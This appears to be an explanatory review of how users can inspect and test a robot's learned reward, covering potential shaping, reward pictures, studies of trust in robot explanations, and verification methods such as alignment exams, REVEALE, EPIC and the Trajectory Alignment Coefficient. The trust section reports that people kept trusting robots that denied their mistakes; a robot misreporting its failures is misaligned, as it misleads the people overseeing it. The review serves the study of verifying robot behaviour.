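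Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the reason in one line, which holds for costs as well as rewards:

new total = old total + γᵀ × Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Here T is the number of steps and γ is the discount per step (1 in the table). The start is the same for every movement, but when γ is below 1, the discounted potential at the end depends on the number of steps. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 at the goal, a two-step route gains 8.1 and a five-step route gains 5.9, which could change the robot's choice. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires the potential to be zero wherever a task ends.

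For tasks that never end, adding a constant is a special case of potential shaping, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. With a discount of 0.99, a potential of 100 everywhere lowers the value of every step by 1. Shaping can also make some steps around a loop look attractive, but according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot still can't improve its total by repeating the loop.

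### Simplifying the reward before drawing it

Jenner and Gleave's program adjusts the potential to find the simplest equivalent reward, then draws that reward. It represents the potential as a table for small grids and usually as a small neural network for larger problems. They use two measures of simplicity. One is the average size of the reward, ignoring its sign, which favours pictures where most steps are blank. The other is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth curves. The program only needs to run the learned reward, so it works with any kind of network.

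In the laptop example, the first measure can reduce the picture to a single coloured step. If the original costs are adjusted using a potential of 2 at the start, 1 beside the wall, 1 above the laptop and 0 at the goal, the step onto the laptop costs 2 and every other step costs 0. The user can immediately see that the robot prefers the wall route, and by how much.

But a potential of −1 above the laptop gives a picture that is equally simple by this measure, in which moving over the laptop is free and leaving it costs 2. Even so, a user who worries about coffee on the laptop would find the first picture much easier to understand. Jenner and Gleave suggest producing one picture for each measure of simplicity and letting the user choose.

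The method also can't turn a badly learned reward into a good one. Rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward than those learned from comparisons, and no potential could close the gap. Treating more rewards as equivalent might remove some of the remaining noise, but the simplified reward might then lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Even when simplification preserves the best behaviour, some versions of a reward are easier to learn from than others, so a robot with limited training may behave differently from what the simplified picture suggests. Jenner and Gleave judged the pictures themselves and did not test them with users.

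### Do explanations make people trust a faulty robot?

Hidden faults are more dangerous if a convincing picture makes people stop looking for them. Explanations often increase trust. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* found that making a robot more explainable increased people's trust in its performance and morals. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports that people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted it more, under all three conditions tested. Visual displays can also be reassuring. One participant in *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange*, a study of people cooperating with a robot, said "Hologram information makes me feel safe and reliable". These results don't show whether the robots deserved the trust.

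Trust also depends on what a robot says about its performance. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 people in a firefighting game in which a robot declined to help immediately. Trust recovered better over time if the robot explained why. Regaining trust is reasonable when the explanation is good, but people can respond in the same way to a bad one. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) found that people who already trusted a robot were more likely to keep trusting it after a failure if it denied the mistake than if it gave other responses. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) found that people rated failing robots higher when the robots showed awareness of the failure.

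Plausibility also seems to matter. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) found that people trusted a robot less when it gave an implausible reason for an offer, that it was eating cookies with friends. A cost map whose dark region grows as the stove gets hotter is highly plausible, but it would look just as plausible if the robot had the wrong weights or had learned the stove's position instead of the distance to it.

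The most direct evidence of overtrust comes from *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), in which a healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to believe the robot, and most often explained the conflict by assuming the person had forgotten or overlooked something. They did so whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency, so transparency did not prevent overtrust, though the study doesn't show that transparency caused it. People may also miss errors in the explanation itself. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Guo and colleagues observed that laypeople struggled to identify false statements in explanations of an agent's behaviour.

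Not every study finds that explanations raise trust. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), people trusted a language-model planner about equally with and without explanations. Suggested reasons are that they cared mainly about whether its plans were correct, and that the explanations revealed the planner's limits.

None of these experiments used a map of a learned cost, so they can only suggest how people would react to one. The closest warning comes from *Engaging with AI* (2025), which studied people making high-stakes decisions with an AI's advice. Visual explanations only slightly improved people's judgement of when to follow it, and were not enough to help them recognise when the advice was wrong. Questions posed by the AI worked better, leading people to follow correct advice more often and incorrect advice less often. A cost display could similarly ask the user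 to mark how far the hand should stay from a hot stove before it shows what the robot has learned.

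## What tests can confirm what the picture suggests?

Users can also judge particular states before they see how the model ranks them. In the simplest test, a program shows the user pairs of states that were left out of training, the user picks the better state in each pair, and the program counts how often the model ranks the pair the same way. The pairs must be new because a network with about 2,900 parameters can match most of its 100 training answers without having learned the rule behind them.

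The number of checks the user needs depends on how often the user and the model disagree. If they disagree on 10 per cent of pairs, the probability that 20 random checks find no disagreement is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. The user needs 29 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one disagreement.

| Pairs on which model and user disagree | Chance that 20 checks all agree | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one | Time at six seconds each |
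|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01 | 14 | 1.4 minutes |
| 10% | 0.12 | 29 | 3 minutes |
| 5% | 0.36 | 59 | 6 minutes |
| 1% | 0.82 | 299 | 30 minutes |

Users also sometimes pick the wrong state by mistake. If this happens 5 per cent of the time, even a perfect model has only a 23 per cent chance of agreeing with all 29 answers. The program can repeat any pair on which the user and the model disagree, which takes a few more seconds and removes most of these mistakes.

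Comparisons about one feature detect wrong values and wrong responses to context. Comparisons of overall preference can also detect wrong weights. Neither kind detects a fault that the test pairs don't cover, such as the cold-stove fault in the simulations.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues scored models on new pairs only with simulated users, but they could also have done so with answers from their user study. The model trained on a participant's first 25 answers could have been tested on the other 75, and the model trained on the first 50 could have been tested on the last 50.

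*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, describes similar comparisons in RoboArena, where people judge robots without knowing which control program each one runs. It also describes researchers who replace the human judge with a learned reward model or a simulated teacher. This saves people's time, but a learned judge may share the robot's mistakes.

### Choosing the pairs to check

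Random pairs are an inefficient way to find a rare but important fault. If 10 of 5,000 dots are wrongly marked as excellent and the planner steers towards them, twenty random pairs have only an 8 per cent chance of including any of them. If the program instead pairs the position the robot rates highest with an ordinary one, the user sees the fault in the first question.

Merker and colleagues scored their learned rewards in a similar way in simulation. They took the 20 movements with the highest learned reward from a test set of 10,000 and calculated their true reward. In a test with a real user, the user would have to judge the movements.

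A program can also look for pairs that the model is likely to get wrong. It could train several networks on different parts of the user's answers, then ask the user about pairs that the networks order differently. If the model is wrong about half of those pairs, five checks have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one error, even if the model is wrong about only 10 per cent of pairs overall.

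A third approach is to check the states where a wrong move would have serious consequences. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) tested a version that compares the value of the best action in a state with the average value of all actions there. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the state counts as critical. A state with a cup of coffee beside a laptop would probably qualify, while one with the cup in the middle of an empty table would not. However, many critical states test the same thing, and the number of questions grew with the size of the environment even when the reward was no more complicated.

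Hand-picked checks can't estimate how often the model is wrong in general. A model that fails five out of ten hard questions may still get 90 per cent of random pairs right, so a user who wants to know the overall error rate needs to test some random pairs too.

### A short exam for the weights

Brown and colleagues wanted a "driver's test", a short list of questions that could certify any robot as aligned, meaning that its behaviour is the best possible under the human's reward. They proved that the right questions can guarantee this when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

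Each question offers two movements, and each correct answer limits the possible weights. In the coffee example, preferring the short detour to the direct route means the ratio of laptop weight to length weight is above 0.8, and preferring the direct route to the long way around the wall means it is below 3. If no other choices arise in this kitchen, any robot that answers both questions correctly will choose as the user would, whether its ratio is 1 or 2.9. A robot with a ratio of 50 fails the second question, although its picture of the laptop feature looks the same.

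To build a complete test, a program works out the best behaviour under the human's reward. In each state, it compares the feature totals that follow from a best action with those that follow from a worse one. Each comparison gives a limit on the reward weights. Most limits are redundant. For example, if the ratio between two weights must exceed 0.8, the test need not check that it exceeds 0.5. The program discards the redundant limits and uses the rest as the test. In a small grid with a goal worth 50, white squares worth −1 and water worth −50, two questions were enough. The robot had to prefer reaching the goal to wandering over more white squares, and prefer white squares to water.

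The guarantee assumes that the human and the robot use the same features and that the robot always acts in the way its reward ranks highest. Calibrated features meet the weighted-sum requirement, but they may not match the user's idea of each feature. A robot with a faulty stove feature could pass a test of its weights and still behave badly, so the user also needs to check the features. The exact test covers only one environment and requires a human who can write down their reward.

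For people who can't state the weights themselves, Brown and colleagues propose asking which of two movements they prefer, estimating the weights from the answers, and reusing some of the questions as an exam for the robot. The program drops duplicate and redundant questions, and those where the two movements are nearly equal in value. In a driving simulation with simulated people, the best exams classified every reward correctly. One of these exams had six questions, selected from 100 preferences. Collecting more than 50 preferences improved accuracy very little.

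The pilot with real preferences was less convincing. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves, and the best exam classified 72 per cent of rewards correctly. They decided which rewards were aligned by judging whether one movement for each seemed reasonable. They admit this is unjustified, because a reward can be wrong in places that this movement never reaches. Exams built from people's preferences can also be too strict. A robot may fail because it ranks two bad movements in the wrong order, even though it would never choose either.

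The user only spends time choosing which of two movements they prefer. At ten seconds each, 50 choices take a little over eight minutes. A program can then test every retrained version of the robot against the same choices without asking the user again, as long as it never trains the robot on them.

### Checking the robot's reasons

A model can pass comparisons for the wrong reason if the test scenes share a coincidence with the training scenes. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, give the example of a self-driving car that has learned from a driver who always stopped for people walking dogs. The demonstrations are consistent with stopping for people whether or not they have dogs, only for people with dogs, for either people or dogs, or for any object, including leaves. None of the demonstrations contains a dog on its own, so new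 comparisons drawn from the same scenes couldn't show which rule the car had learned.

Their method, REVEALE, makes the reasons part of the test:

1. The agent learns a reward from pairs of movements, in each of which the person has marked the better one.
2. The person picks a state and asks for an explanation. The agent gives the reward there and how much each feature influences it.
3. The person accepts or rejects the explanation.
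4. After a rejection, the agent shows explanations from two other rewards that also fit the demonstrations, and the person picks the one closer to what they meant.
5. The agent updates its reward and repeats the process until the person accepts the explanations for all the chosen states.

In the dog example, the user could notice that dogs have almost no influence, even in a scene where someone is holding the lead. The same check could reveal that a kitchen robot had learned to avoid red objects instead of sharp ones.

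Mahmud and colleagues tested this with simulated feedback in five small domains, including the dog scenario, a grid with lava that never appeared in the demonstrations, and a game in which coins and enemies had fixed colours until the test. The agent got 256 demonstration pairs and 64 choices between explanations in each of the three domains with weighted-sum rewards. In the two with neural-network rewards, it got 1,024 pairs and 256 choices. The researchers then measured how well each learned reward predicted preferences on 2,000 new pairs of movements.

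REVEALE did better than learning from ranked movements alone in all five domains. The ranking-only method was nearly perfect on its own demonstration data but made errors in new situations, and extra demonstrations did not fix them. Its accuracy stopped improving at 128 pairs for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks, in tests that went up to 2,048.

Explanations that gave the direction of each feature's influence were the most accurate in four domains. Explanations that gave only the size of that influence could show that lava or dogs were important, but not whether the agent should seek or avoid them.

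In theory, the process can be quick when the reward is a weighted sum. Each choice between two random explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven choices should remove about 99 per cent of it, though the experiments used many more. At ten seconds each, 64 choices would take about 11 minutes and 256 would take about 43. Lists of feature influences may take longer to compare than pictures. Nobody has measured how well people make these choices, and a person who accepts a plausible but wrong explanation ends the test too early.

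### Changing a movement and comparing rewards

The scenes that exposed reversed rules in image-based rewards were altered by hand, so a researcher had to guess what to change. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) automates a similar check for movements. Its program takes part of a movement, creates an alternative that starts in the same state, and shows the average reward per step for both. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the user can guess that the reward penalises swerving or being close to that lane.

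The program scores each pair of movements using a weighted sum of six criteria. The two movements should have clearly different rewards but otherwise be similar, and both should be short. They should start at a point where the choice of action matters, and the alternative should be something the robot might plausibly do. Each pair should also differ from those already shown.

Wehner and colleagues compared two ways of finding good pairs, using random alternatives as a baseline. The first is a tree search that tries many sequences of actions from each state of the original movement and concentrates on the branches that have scored well so far. The second makes three deviations from the original movement and then follows the robot's usual behaviour.

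The researchers tested the pairs on a reward learned in a grid that represents a burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A neural network stood in for the human. It received 46 hand-designed measurements of each movement, such as the average distance to an object, and learned from 800 pairs to predict the rewards. The researchers then compared its predictions with the real rewards on new pairs. The tree search worked best and random alternatives worst, but the correlation between predicted and real rewards never exceeded about 0.60, so the predictions explained at most roughly a third of the variation in reward.

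This is weak evidence that the pairs would help a person. Few people would look at 800 pairs, which would take more than two hours at ten seconds each. But a person might learn more from ten pairs than this network could, because people already know what fires and laptops are. The tree search takes about 15 seconds to produce a pair and the faster method about 5, so a program would have to prepare the pairs in advance.

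Counterfactual trajectories can expose faults in how the robot rates whole movements, including wrong trade-offs between features. But the average cost per state hides mistakes that depend on a path's length. In the earlier example, an extra cost of 0.1 per state made the robot carry coffee over the laptop, because the detour had 28 states and the direct route had 20. The detour's average cost was lower, at 0.16 per state against 0.21, so a user who saw only the averages would expect the robot to take the detour. A display should therefore show the totals as well.

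### Measuring the distance to a known reward

If the correct reward is available, a program can compare the learned one with it directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC, which ignores differences that never change the best behaviour. It first removes potential shaping by correcting the reward for each step from s to s′ by action a:

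corrected reward = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and γ is the discount per step. If shaping raises the reward for entering s′, it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ to match, and the two changes cancel. The program then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of steps and converts it into a distance:

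distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, opposite rewards have a distance of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5.

EPIC can therefore show when rewards that look different are equivalent, and when rewards that produce the same behaviour are not. Gleave and colleagues drew four rewards for a three-by-three grid. Two looked different but had an EPIC distance of 0. Another two had a distance of 0.27, even though they led to the same behaviour as long as the agent moved reliably. If the agent could slip, one of these rewards made it worth taking a more heavily penalised path away from a cliff. Watching a robot only on a surface with good grip would not reveal this kind of difference.

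The result depends on which steps the program samples. To show this, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a maze. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned from preferences. Agents trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.19 (higher is better).

| Reward | Distance, random movements | Distance, expert movements | Distance, mixture of both | Return of trained agents |
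|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

With random or expert movements alone, Mirage looks better than the learned reward, although it produces far worse behaviour. Only the mixture of both reaches the false goal often enough to reveal the flaw. A user would likewise miss such an error if their test pairs never included the few dots wrongly marked as excellent.

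EPIC takes none of the user's time, and a rough calculation for a simple task took 17 seconds. But it compares two rewards, and a kitchen user has no correct one to compare against. A user who could write one down would not need to teach the robot by answering questions. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing models trained with different methods or data and putting more trust in large groups of similar ones. A program could compare models trained on different halves of a user's answers. A large distance would show that the answers were not enough to determine the reward, but a small one would be less informative, since both models could have learned the same coincidental pattern.

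Later work found further limits. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's correction evaluates a learned reward on steps unlike those it was trained on, where its values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of this type guarantees that a small distance means a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst behaviour. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses comparisons where only a few steps are available.

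### Using a person's ranking as the reference

The alignment score that helped practitioners choose between rewards for a food-and-water task avoids the need for a correct reward. Muslimani and colleagues call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some movements, and the program compares every pair in this ranking with the order under the reward. Without ties,

score = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

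A score of 1 means that the reward and people rank every pair in the same order, and −1 means that they disagree on every pair. If a reward gives a car 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, a drive with a 10 per cent chance of crashing averages 4. The reward therefore ranks that drive above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. These four cases make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

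In the food-and-water task, scores from 12 ranked movements closely tracked those from 1,200. A person who ranks 12 movements in order covers all 66 pairs without answering 66 separate questions. The movements have to be varied, so the researchers took them from agents partly trained on different rewards.

This study also comes closest to combining a test with a display. In one condition, participants saw the score and a plot with lines linking each movement's place in the expert's ranking to its place in the reward's ranking. They chose the better reward 95 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent with the score alone, so the plot added little accuracy. But 73 per cent liked this combination best, and one participant said it showed "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not". Average decision times were 40 to 50 per cent shorter with the score than without it, but neither difference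 was significant after correction, and the times exclude the work of producing the ranking.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then tested whether the score helps people repair a reward. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the total reward for both movements in each pair, and six also saw the score, which updated with every adjustment. Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five (p = 0.042). The six also reported about 30 per cent less workload. The groups were so small that the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The six also still made an average of 44 adjustments each, which would be too much work for someone in a kitchen.

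### A test beside the cost map

No one appears to have combined these checks with a map of a robot's learned cost. One could add them to the slider display as follows, though this is a proposal that would need testing with users:

1. While the user teaches a feature, the program keeps every fifth answer out of training. Out of 100 answers, this gives 20 checks at no extra cost in time.
2. Before showing the picture, the program asks about nine more random pairs and ten chosen ones. The chosen pairs include the robot's best-rated positions, both ends of the slider and combinations of contexts that the slider doesn't reach.
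3. The user makes three choices between complete movements, which test the weights.
4. The display shows the picture, the number of random checks that agreed, and a marker on every state in a pair where the model and the user disagreed.

The extra questions take a little under three minutes, at six seconds per pair and 15 seconds per movement choice. The markers would help the user interpret the failures, because several failures in one region suggest that the feature is wrong there, while a single one may be a slip. When the two states in a pair have different contexts, the display would have to show two clouds side by side.

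If the program uses the failed pairs to retrain the robot, it needs new pairs for the next test. The same applies when a score is used for training. In the second part of their 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues train rewards to maximise a smooth version of the alignment coefficient. This can produce better rewards, but a high score on the training pairs is then no longer independent evidence that the robot has learned what the person wants.
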